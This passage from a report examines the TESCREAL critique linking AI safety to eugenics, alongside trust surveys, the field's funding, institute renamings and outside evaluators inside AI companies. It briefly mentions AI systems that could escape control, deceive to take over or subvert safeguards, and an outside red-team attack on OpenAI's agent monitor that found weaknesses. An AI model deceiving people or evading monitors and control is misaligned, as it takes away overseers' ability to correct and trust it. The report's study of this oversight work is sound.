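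Zhang measured trust in the same survey that told people about *Nature*'s endorsement, so some of the damage may have faded since. But Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure it had done so, which suggests that the news changed their opinion of the journal rather than just reminding them of an old grievance.

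This result only partly supports the caution of the geneticists' committee of 1968, because *Nature* had chosen between two candidates in a bitter election. Zhang cites an earlier experiment in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. When Robert Murray wanted his society to speak about sickle cell screening in 1972, the policy was within its members' expertise, so his case is much closer to the climate one.

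### Surveys of trust

The political divide in trust was already large among participants in Zhang's experiment who saw only the design notice and did not hear about the endorsement. In that group, Trump supporters' trust in US scientists was 0.76 standard deviations below Biden supporters' on expertise and 0.94 below on impartiality.

Differences by race seem much smaller. In a survey of nearly 7,900 Americans, *Racial Climate on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research* reports average trust in researchers of 8.53 among white participants and 7.75 among Black participants, a gap of only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Trust in research was lower where the measure of fatal police shootings was higher. If that link is causal, some distrust of researchers comes from events they did not cause and their apologies don't address.

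These surveys asked about researchers or scientists in general. Comparable figures for geneticists or AI researchers are scarce, because pollsters more often ask what people think of genetic technology or AI itself. To find out whether its reforms had worked, a field would first have to pay for regular surveys about its own researchers.

### Who takes part in research

Opinions are only a rough guide to whether people will join a study. Katz, Kegeles and colleagues (2008) compared Black, white and Hispanic Americans in *Awareness of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study and the US Presidential Apology*. They surveyed 1,133 adults in Alabama, Connecticut and Texas in 1999 and 2000, according to KFF Health News' *Blacks Willing To Participate in Medical Research Despite Awareness of Tuskegee Study*. Black respondents were four times as likely as white respondents to know about the Tuskegee study, and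 two to three times as likely to say they would take part in medical research despite knowing about it or the apology. Another survey, of 826 Black and white adults in three cities, found no link between knowing about Tuskegee and willingness to take part. Neither survey can show whether Clinton's 1997 apology helped, because both lack a comparison from before it.

People's actual decisions support the same conclusion. *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?* combined 20 mostly American studies that recorded who consented, and found that minorities agreed about as often as white people. Consent records are better evidence than survey answers, but they cover only people whom researchers invited. The American Society of Human Genetics partly blamed mistrust for the small share of people of non-European ancestry in genomic studies. The consent figures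 suggest that whom researchers invite matters at least as much.

Consent rates also leave out communities that withdraw altogether. In 2002 the Navajo Nation, which has the largest reservation in the United States, placed a moratorium on genetic research within its jurisdiction. A year later the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, banned Arizona State University employees from their land after learning how the university's researchers had reused the diabetes samples. The case was settled in 2010 for about $17,000 to each of 41 members, so no court decided whether the researchers had needed fresh consent.

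The tribes had several reasons for distrust. Senzon and Jiang (2026), in *Eugenics and Indigenous Mistrust*, report that the federal Indian Health Service sterilised between a quarter and a half of Indigenous women of childbearing age, though the wide range shows that the count is uncertain. They also cite the Hopi geneticist Frank Dukepoo, who explained that Indigenous communities opposed the commercial use of their samples because they do not accept that anyone can buy, sell or own life. An apology for eugenics would not resolve that objection, which is about who controls the samples now.

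Some researchers have started to address control directly. *Practical approaches to inclusive recruitment practices in Parkinson's disease research* describes a project whose Black advisers wanted it to acknowledge past racism when speaking to participants. The project also published a list of the permitted uses of everyone's data and samples. Its organisers offer this as good practice but do not report its effect on recruitment. The list at least gives participants commitments they can hold the researchers to, which the Havasupai did not have.

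## The argument that AI safety research has discredited roots

Eugenicists helped to found human genetics, mental testing and demography, but scholars disagree about whether AI safety research has any meaningful connection with eugenics. AI safety research began much later, around 2000, among a few people who feared that machines more intelligent than humans would escape human control. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have made the best-known case for a connection. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement they now criticise and worked largely on AI safety.

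### Gebru and Torres's argument

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres mainly criticize the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to enhance humans with technology. Extropians and cosmists want to fill space with new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists look for ways to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

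Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper in detail. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism.
2. The other movements have close ties to transhumanism, and they share members and rich backers, such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried.
3. The movements also share ideas, including a preoccupation with IQ and a belief that AGI will bring either utopia or extinction.
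4. These ideas drive the race to build AGI.
5. The race already harms people, and marginalised groups suffer most.

Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to build AGI serves eugenic ideals, and that researchers should instead build systems for well-defined tasks. They also accuse AGI companies of calling themselves safety organisations while selling unsafe products. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Torres made the broader claim that AI safety as a field "emerged directly" out of the TESCREAL movement.

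*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a study of the dispute between AI ethics and AI alignment (the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend), reports that some critics think these ideologies undermine alignment's "moral and intellectual legitimacy". The older fields lost legitimacy in much the same way. But the argument combines claims about origins, people, ideas and effects, and some of these have much better evidence than others.

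### Descent from Julian Huxley

Julian Huxley, the biologist who gave transhumanism its name in a 1957 essay, was a eugenicist. He signed a 1927 letter asking British geneticists to support a sterilisation bill, and he was president of the Eugenics Society when its council resolved in 1960 to pursue "crypto-eugenics". He was a leading figure at the 1962 London conference where Francis Crick proposed taxing children. An essay from the University of Fribourg concludes from this history that transhumanism is "just eugenics in a new guise".

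Globaia, a guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, dates the organised movement to the late 1980s, thirty years after Huxley's essay. Its members adopted his word and his hope that people could deliberately improve the species, but nobody seems to have shown that they also inherited his society's money, members or journal. The American Eugenics Society kept its own when it changed its name in 1972, so it was tied far more closely to its past than the Extropians were to Huxley.

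Most transhumanists also want people to choose enhancements for themselves. Gebru and Torres answer that eugenics had a second wave in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of changing people within one generation without controlling who had children. Whether this counts as eugenics depends on the definition. An adult who takes a drug to improve their memory is not practising eugenics in Galton's sense or in Sear's, because the drug changes nobody's descendants and no one has judged which groups should reproduce. Choosing embryos for intelligence comes closer, particularly if the aim is to improve humanity.

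### People and money

The claim that the movements share people is much easier to support. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the field widely known, posted to the Extropians' mailing list as a student in the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the first AI safety institute and the rationalist community, also posted there. Torres adds that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had a long history in the movement before co-founding DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

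Torres also told Hendrix that AGI would almost certainly not be a subject of discussion today if these ideologies had never existed. This claim is harder to accept, because Meta and Alibaba have built general-purpose models without founders of this kind, although they may have done so only because OpenAI had shown that it was worthwhile.

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told Hendrix that Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors outside the community to take a semester off teaching to do research. She said they regarded the money as an ordinary grant and did not ask about the ideas behind it. Such professors are hardly transhumanists, but the funder still influenced which problems they studied, as the Pioneer Fund did when it paid for comparisons between races.

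### Bostrom's email

In January 2023 Bostrom heard that someone was searching the Extropians' archive for embarrassing material, so he published the worst of his messages first. Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* quotes the 1996 message, in which he wrote that Black people were "more stupid than whites" and that he liked this sentence and thought it was true. In the same message, he used a racial slur to show how most people would hear the sentence.

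In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views "then or now". He said unequal schooling, food and health care cause inequality between people, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He said he had no expertise on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, and left that debate to others. He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" but favoured wide parental choice over embryos, including some choices that would count as enhancement.

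Habiba Banu responded on the Effective Altruism Forum with *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*. In the discussion, critics called the apology defensive because it dwelt on the age of the email and Bostrom's fear of a smear campaign. One defender said the real question was whether he had to lie about ambiguous evidence. Other effective altruists thought the email was trivial compared with his work on human survival. Oxford University investigated, and in August 2023 told Bostrom it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He posted the finding below the apology.

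Bostrom's apology deals well with the slur but badly with the claim about intelligence, because he repudiated the email without ever saying that its factual claim lacked support. He didn't need to be a geneticist to say so, because in 1996, the year of his email, the American Psychological Association's task force found no support for a genetic explanation. The American human geneticists had run into the same difficulty over Arthur Jensen.

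The email is evidence about one founder of the field as a student. The defence that his work was too important to put at risk is more worrying, because it would excuse almost anything a founder did. Neither is relevant to whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Embryos, IQ and the definition of intelligence

Bostrom's published work is better evidence than his email that AI safety inherited eugenic ideas. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's future, he listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children and make the species less capable. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reports that critics called this concern eugenicist. Galton had the same worry. But Bostrom thought it unimportant, because IQ scores had been rising and technology would change humanity long before natural selection could.

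In 2014 Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a paper on choosing embryos for intelligence. Shulman had worked on it as a research fellow at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They calculated how many IQ points parents could gain for a child by selecting embryos with a perfect genetic score. The genetic part of IQ would vary among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, so the average gain would be 4.2 points from choosing the best of two embryos, 11.5 from the best of ten and 18.8 from the best of a hundred. The gain with ten embryos is well above what the scores on sale in 2026 could offer. Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger effects if scientists learned to turn stem cells from a chosen embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them and select again, which would allow several generations of selection in a laboratory.

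In *New Paper* (2013), MIRI suggested that this technique might be one of only two technologies able to raise human intelligence enough to improve the odds of safe AI, along with copying a human brain in software. But MIRI could not tell whether more intelligent people would help. They might be wiser about AI, but they might also build dangerous systems sooner, because that work is easier to divide among many researchers than the work of making AI safe.

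MIRI's view of embryo selection is the closest link between eugenic thinking and AI safety research. MIRI judged embryo selection by its effect on humanity's future and gave little weight to the couple's own wishes. Frederick Osborn had thought about family planning in a similar way. But MIRI did not rank races or classes, and nobody there proposed compulsion. Embryo selection never became part of how researchers try to make AI safe. They train models on human judgements, study what happens inside them and monitor what they do, none of which depends on anyone's genes.

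Gebru and Torres also point to "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper Microsoft researchers published in March 2023 about their many tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper's first version took its definition of intelligence, "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience, from the 1994 newspaper statement that Jensen, Richard Lynn and J. Philippe Rushton signed. The researchers later removed the citation.

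The definition doesn't mention heredity or race, and GPT-4 would have done just as well on the tests under a different definition. Computer scientists had published formal definitions of machine intelligence by 2007, so the team had alternatives. The team was probably careless, like many of the researchers who used Lynn's national IQ scores without looking into their source. The example is also weak evidence about safety research, since the team was measuring how capable the model was.

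The argument for AI risk doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, so it could hold even if the whole idea of general intelligence goes back to Charles Spearman's *g*, as Gebru and Torres could still argue. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) compares himself with GPT-4 and finds each better at some things. His version of the argument requires only that a machine could far surpass people in the abilities needed to take over the world, such as deception.

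### Do present harms follow?

Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it is for. They also object to the environmental damage from training large models, the exploitation of workers, and the way companies avoid responsibility by treating their software as if it were a person. Most of these objections do not depend on the history of eugenics. For example, social media companies underpaid the people who moderated violent posts long before they were interested in AGI.

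They also think talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his heart is on the safety side, replies that a public worried about one danger from AI may become more interested in the others. He cites two early studies. In one, AI ethics seems to have gained attention and resources during 2023, when warnings about extinction were at their height. In the other, people who had first read about safety concerns became more willing to support work on problems such as bias. He doesn't claim that either study settles the matter.

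Critics can also object to the emphasis on AGI without appealing to its intellectual origins. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the watchdog AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks the attention paid to superintelligence gets in the way of governing existing models.

### Brennan, Hughes and Sennesh reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan points out that Gebru and Torres's bundle includes bitter opponents. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths of the sick and starving. Brennan grants that the two men share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to other stars. But Democrats and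 Republicans also share assumptions about voting and free speech that a visitor from the Middle Ages would need explained.

So the label helps explain the conversation, but it isn't enough to infer what a particular member wants to do about AI, which is the subject of most disputes about AI policy. Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on this question, having supported a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one.

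Brennan also says that many people accept the arguments about AI risk without accepting transhumanism, and that many who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. But Gebru and Torres had already written that the ideologies drive the race even though not everyone in it believes them. Brennan's reply works better against Torres's other writing, which often treats the seven movements as one dangerous creed.

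The sociologist James Hughes, who directs a transhumanist institute, and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the argument from the left in their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (linked from *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, a 2025 Bungacast episode with both of them). As the essay's title suggests, they think the acronym condemns people by association and that socialists need a hopeful vision of technology. Torres partly agreed with such left-wing critics, telling Hendrix there was "maybe something to" the complaint that the left lacks a compelling picture of the future.

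Gebru and Torres describe overlapping groups whose members mostly published their ideas and announced their donations, so "conspiracy theory" is the wrong description of their argument. The charge of guilt by association is fairer, at least where they extend criticism of Huxley or Bostrom to people who have never read either. But the existence of a left-wing futurist tradition does not separate transhumanism from eugenics, because Hermann Muller and J. B. S. Haldane were both on the left and both hoped for a better kind of eugenics.

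### When origins count as evidence

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its origin ("genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes). Ronald Fisher wrote early papers in the offices of the Eugenics Education Society, but his statistics are still correct. Similarly, even if Yudkowsky came to fear AI because he was a transhumanist, AI may still be dangerous.

Häggström argues that people could build a machine far better than them at whatever it takes to gain control, that this may happen fairly soon, and that such a machine may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless its makers take great care. A critic would have to refute this argument, which doesn't involve IQ tests, space colonies or the moral claims of future people. Häggström complains that AI ethicists who dismiss the danger rarely say which step is wrong.

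Origins do matter when someone asks to be believed on trust. Suppose a group of people would have warned of catastrophe whether or not one was coming, because their culture had taught them to expect it. Then the warning W is equally likely if the risk R is real or not, and by Bayes' rule

P(R | W) = P(R)

The group's warning should not change an outsider's estimate of the risk. So even fully exposing the group's motives would not show that AI is safe. It would only mean that outsiders had to look at the arguments and evidence themselves.

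Many outsiders have now done so. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Some may have picked up the idea from the movement, but most were not recruited by it.

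A field's origins can also explain which questions its researchers never ask. Demographers who stopped discussing the quality of populations still assumed that other people's births were the problem. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) looks for a similar gap in AI safety. Silva and Serena Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking ethics. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva connects this omission with the eugenic roots that Gebru and Torres describe.

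The classification method partly explains this result. The model had to put each paper in a single category, and Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, so almost any paper about a racist AI system would have counted as ethics. Other AI researchers also rarely focus on race. The eight safety papers that mention race are about 0.4% of safety research, while papers focused on race are also about 0.4% of the whole collection, and only about 0.2% outside the ethics conferences. Mentioning race is an easier standard to meet than focusing on it, so this comparison isn't especially favorable to safety research. Still, transhumanism can't be the main reason for a lack of attention to race across machine learning as a whole.

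Silva's evidence from company policies is more persuasive. The safety frameworks of the leading developers set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most set none for racial discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere named by Silva as exceptions. A movement used to reasoning about the survival of all humanity could easily overlook a harm that falls on one part of it. A less damning explanation is that when these companies wrote their policies, discrimination law already covered hiring and lending, while no law covered an AI system that escaped control. Deciding between these explanations would require asking the people who drafted the frameworks.

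The critics' opponents also argue from origins. After complaining that AI ethicists don't engage with his arguments, Häggström offers psychological explanations for their attitude. Brennan attributes Torres's criticism to a rejection of technological progress. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, traces the critics' language to twentieth-century disputes about Christian prophecy. Gebru and Torres could still be right even if any of these explanations were true.

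### The attack from the political right

Conservatives also trace AI safety to effective altruism, but they want AI companies to move faster and they seldom mention eugenics. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI at the time, accused the AI company Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by supporting requirements that only large companies can afford to meet.

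The attacks increased in September 2026, as leading AI companies began calling for a coordinated slowdown. Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Strom made the argument from origins most plainly in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (2026). Bankman-Fried's company FTX did invest $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, and he is now in prison for fraud, but his crimes are not evidence about what Anthropic's models can do. Forlini reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) that critics see the administration's campaign as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

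The conservative version of the argument is more selective. Gebru and Torres group Musk, Thiel and Andreessen with the effective altruists, but Republicans who attack effective altruism usually count these men as allies. Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he opposed, so in his view Yudkowsky and Gebru are on the same side.

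Alexander, a rationalist blogger, answers the charge of regulatory capture partly by noting that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. This is good evidence that they are sincere. Torres also says that they came to the industry with these beliefs already formed. Torres's criticism and the charge of regulatory capture therefore undermine each other to some extent, because people who have feared AI since the 1990s did not invent the fear to protect their market share.

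Sincere people can still ask for rules that happen to favour them, so the charge of capture has to be settled rule by rule. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks has proposed an alternative, which is to rely on product liability to keep AI companies careful, with no system of official approval. Under liability law, a company pays after its product has hurt someone, so it has a reason to avoid harms it could afford to pay for. It has much less reason to avoid a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, and in the worst cases safety researchers describe, nobody would be alive to sue.

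## How AI safety organisations have responded

Critics on the left and the right trace AI safety research to a small circle of donors, and grant records largely support this. Open Philanthropy, which has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025, began funding the field in 2015, when very few other philanthropists took it seriously. It mainly helped Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give away their fortune. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Open Philanthropy's founders and many of its early employees were sympathetic to effective altruism.

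### One main donor, and the collapse of FTX

According to public grant records, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million, and the effective altruists' Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4 million, some of which came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy supplied about 57% of what these three funders gave. Its share falls to about 40% if the AI companies' own safety teams, which cost very roughly $32 million a year, are counted. Both percentages cover only work on the dangers of advanced AI, and would be smaller if research on fairness or privacy were included.

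Open Philanthropy also paid to train researchers. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some Stanford students were running as a side project. It became MATS, which now takes around 100 people at a time. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), more than 80% of its former students work full-time in the field, and they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies and government institutes. The Milbank Memorial Fund had a similar position in American demography in the 1930s.

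The field briefly had another very large donor in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, opened its Future Fund in February and had granted about $32 million to AI safety by August, a faster rate than Open Philanthropy's the following year. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Many recipients had to return grants dated after 11 August, although they had done nothing wrong. The fraud at FTX also became the easiest argument against effective altruism, and it hurt the reputations of people who worked on AI safety, whether or not they had taken the money.

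Losing the Future Fund must have made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy admitted that it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation were still "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It wanted other donors partly to correct its blind spots. For example, it had been slow to increase its spending on technical research, and was glad that a separate fund had been making its own choices in the meantime. Its technical grants then more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

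### Three new names

In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's communications director explains why the organisation stopped calling itself Open Philanthropy. It was working with more donors and did not want people to equate it with Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. People also confused it with better-known organisations. The word "Open" no longer fitted because, as the organisation grew, it became impractical to publish notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, as staff had done in the early years. The director does not mention effective altruism or FTX.

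This was mostly rebranding, since the mission, the main donors and the way of choosing causes stayed the same. It differed from Frederick Osborn's rebranding of American eugenics because Osborn wanted to pursue an aim without naming it, while Coefficient Giving announced that its aims had not changed. Its old name also did not contain a disgraced word. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, was franker about effective altruism when Smith asked him in 2026. He said that the effective altruist label had "a lot of baggage", that the movement's goal was still close to the core of his organisation's work, and that he still funded much of the movement's infrastructure.

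Some of the work did change, with each programme becoming a fund that other donors can join. Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation supplied just over $100 million in 2024 and more than $200 million in 2025, out of a total of over $1 billion. But there used to be one central database of grants, and now each fund displays its own featured grants, which may make it harder for outsiders to total what each recipient gets.

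Governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of the other two bodies. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, the world's first state-backed one, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team at the institute, in partnership with the Home Office. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes an official statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

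When the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports his comment alongside criticism from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies whether data and AI serve the public. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was disappointed by what he saw as a pivot away from safety and towards national security. In the US, the AI Now Institute's critical *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* cited the Security Institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory.

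Hogarth seems to be right about most of the research. A ministerial statement dated ten days after the renaming still included dangers from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute also took up work on keeping control of AI systems that try to subvert their safeguards. But Birtwhistle was partly right too, because when ministers publicly ruled out bias, they removed from the institute's agenda the kind of harm that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres accuse the field of neglecting.

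The American change was more openly political. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in CIO Dive). The centre stayed inside NIST, the federal standards agency, which described it as industry's main point of contact for testing (NIST, 2025). According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), it would still evaluate AI systems and write guidance, but would give more attention to the systems' commercial potential.

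In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) interprets the institute's new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, sees the same core mission under a new name. Their accounts differ partly because the testing continued while the official reason for it changed. The US and UK governments both dropped the word "safety", which most people like, apparently because it had come to suggest regulation or disputes over speech.

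### Public institutes, journals and new donors

Whatever they are called, the public institutes are a real reform, because they employ scientists whose salaries do not depend on effective altruists. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that preceded its institute. The American effort was less independent of the old donors. The National Science Foundation's first $20 million programme on AI safety included $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Berger told Smith that the institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. He isn't neutral, since he would like philanthropists to fill the gap, but his account is easy to believe because his own organisation competes for people who could earn millions of dollars a year at an AI company.

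More of the research now goes through peer review, as Silva's count of safety papers at AI conferences showed, but some of the most influential work still appears elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, publishes its assessments on its own website, and people discuss them on the rationalist forum LessWrong. Publishing this way is much faster than going through a journal, which matters when a model may be obsolete within months, but no independent editor can reject the work.

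METR has gone further than most in finding new donors. It lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Some of its support still comes through funds close to effective altruism, including Tallinn's, but it does not name Coefficient Giving as a donor.

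Other organisations still take large grants from the main donor, Coefficient Giving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, received $36 million from it in November 2025. Epoch AI collects data on AI progress that newspapers and governments use, and its *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees want no single donor to provide more than half of their money, and Coefficient Giving sometimes matches other donors' gifts to help them achieve this. It also advises more than 20 other donors on what to fund, so a grantee can have several donors who all relied on the same advice.

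The next wave of money may create a worse problem, because much of it would come from the AI companies' own shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that this would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, mostly held by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic's executives. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If the companies' shareholders pay for most of the scrutiny, a fall in AI share prices would also cut their critics' budgets. METR's refusal of employees' donations therefore looks sensible, although smaller groups may not be able to afford the same rule.

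### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. It required evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. The METR team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's laptops, and the company has encouraged its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although those examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation.

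Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

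The first results came on 5 November. Anthropic had agreed to an early warning threshold for the risk of AI speeding up AI research too much. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, a judgement that a paid consultant might have hesitated to publish.

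The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), has a larger gap. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it printed a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it means, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's.

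OpenAI has also given outside researchers access. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and reported finding several new weaknesses in October. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if OpenAI releases the model before the findings are published.

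### Who stayed

The independence of outside evaluators depends on the people doing the work, many of whom know each other well. Ajeya Cotra worked on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy until 2025, then joined METR, and in the summer of 2026 was one of three people who investigated a serious incident at OpenAI. Another of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was an unpaid adviser to METR. METR discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its staff had close personal ties to organisations that benefited from its grants.

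Unlike Osborn's correspondence, these connections have not been hidden. Disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't bring more people into the group. Political opponents have also noticed the connections. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* described how Jason Matheny, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, had hired staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The newspaper reports that some people call this a conflict of interest. These ties do not show that anyone gave bad advice, but a government that takes staff from one network will hear fewer objections to that network's assumptions.

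The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which was for years the field's most prestigious academic centre, closed on 16 April 2024. By the institute's account, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute gave administrative reasons for the closure and did not mention the email for which Bostrom had apologised the year before. The freeze began well before the email came out, so the email cannot have been the original cause, though it probably made matters worse.

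The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute did little to stop AI safety research. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at the institute, had already become independent, and at least one METR researcher had been a summer fellow there. Historians think that eugenics in Britain suffered badly when Lionel Penrose deprived it of its academic home at University College London. AI safety was in a much stronger position by 2024 because its researchers could move to companies, nonprofits and government institutes, most of which paid better than Oxford.

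No leading AI safety organisation seems to have published a review of the field's history like the one American human geneticists wrote about theirs. AI safety has no sterilisations to account for, but a history of its funding and ideas would still be useful. The people best placed to write one have mostly left it to their critics.

### Should the field be wider?

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office, published "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science*. They argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values a safe system should follow. They wanted researchers to study the institutions and people around an AI system as well as the system itself, because a technically well-behaved model can still do harm if a bad employer or government controls it.

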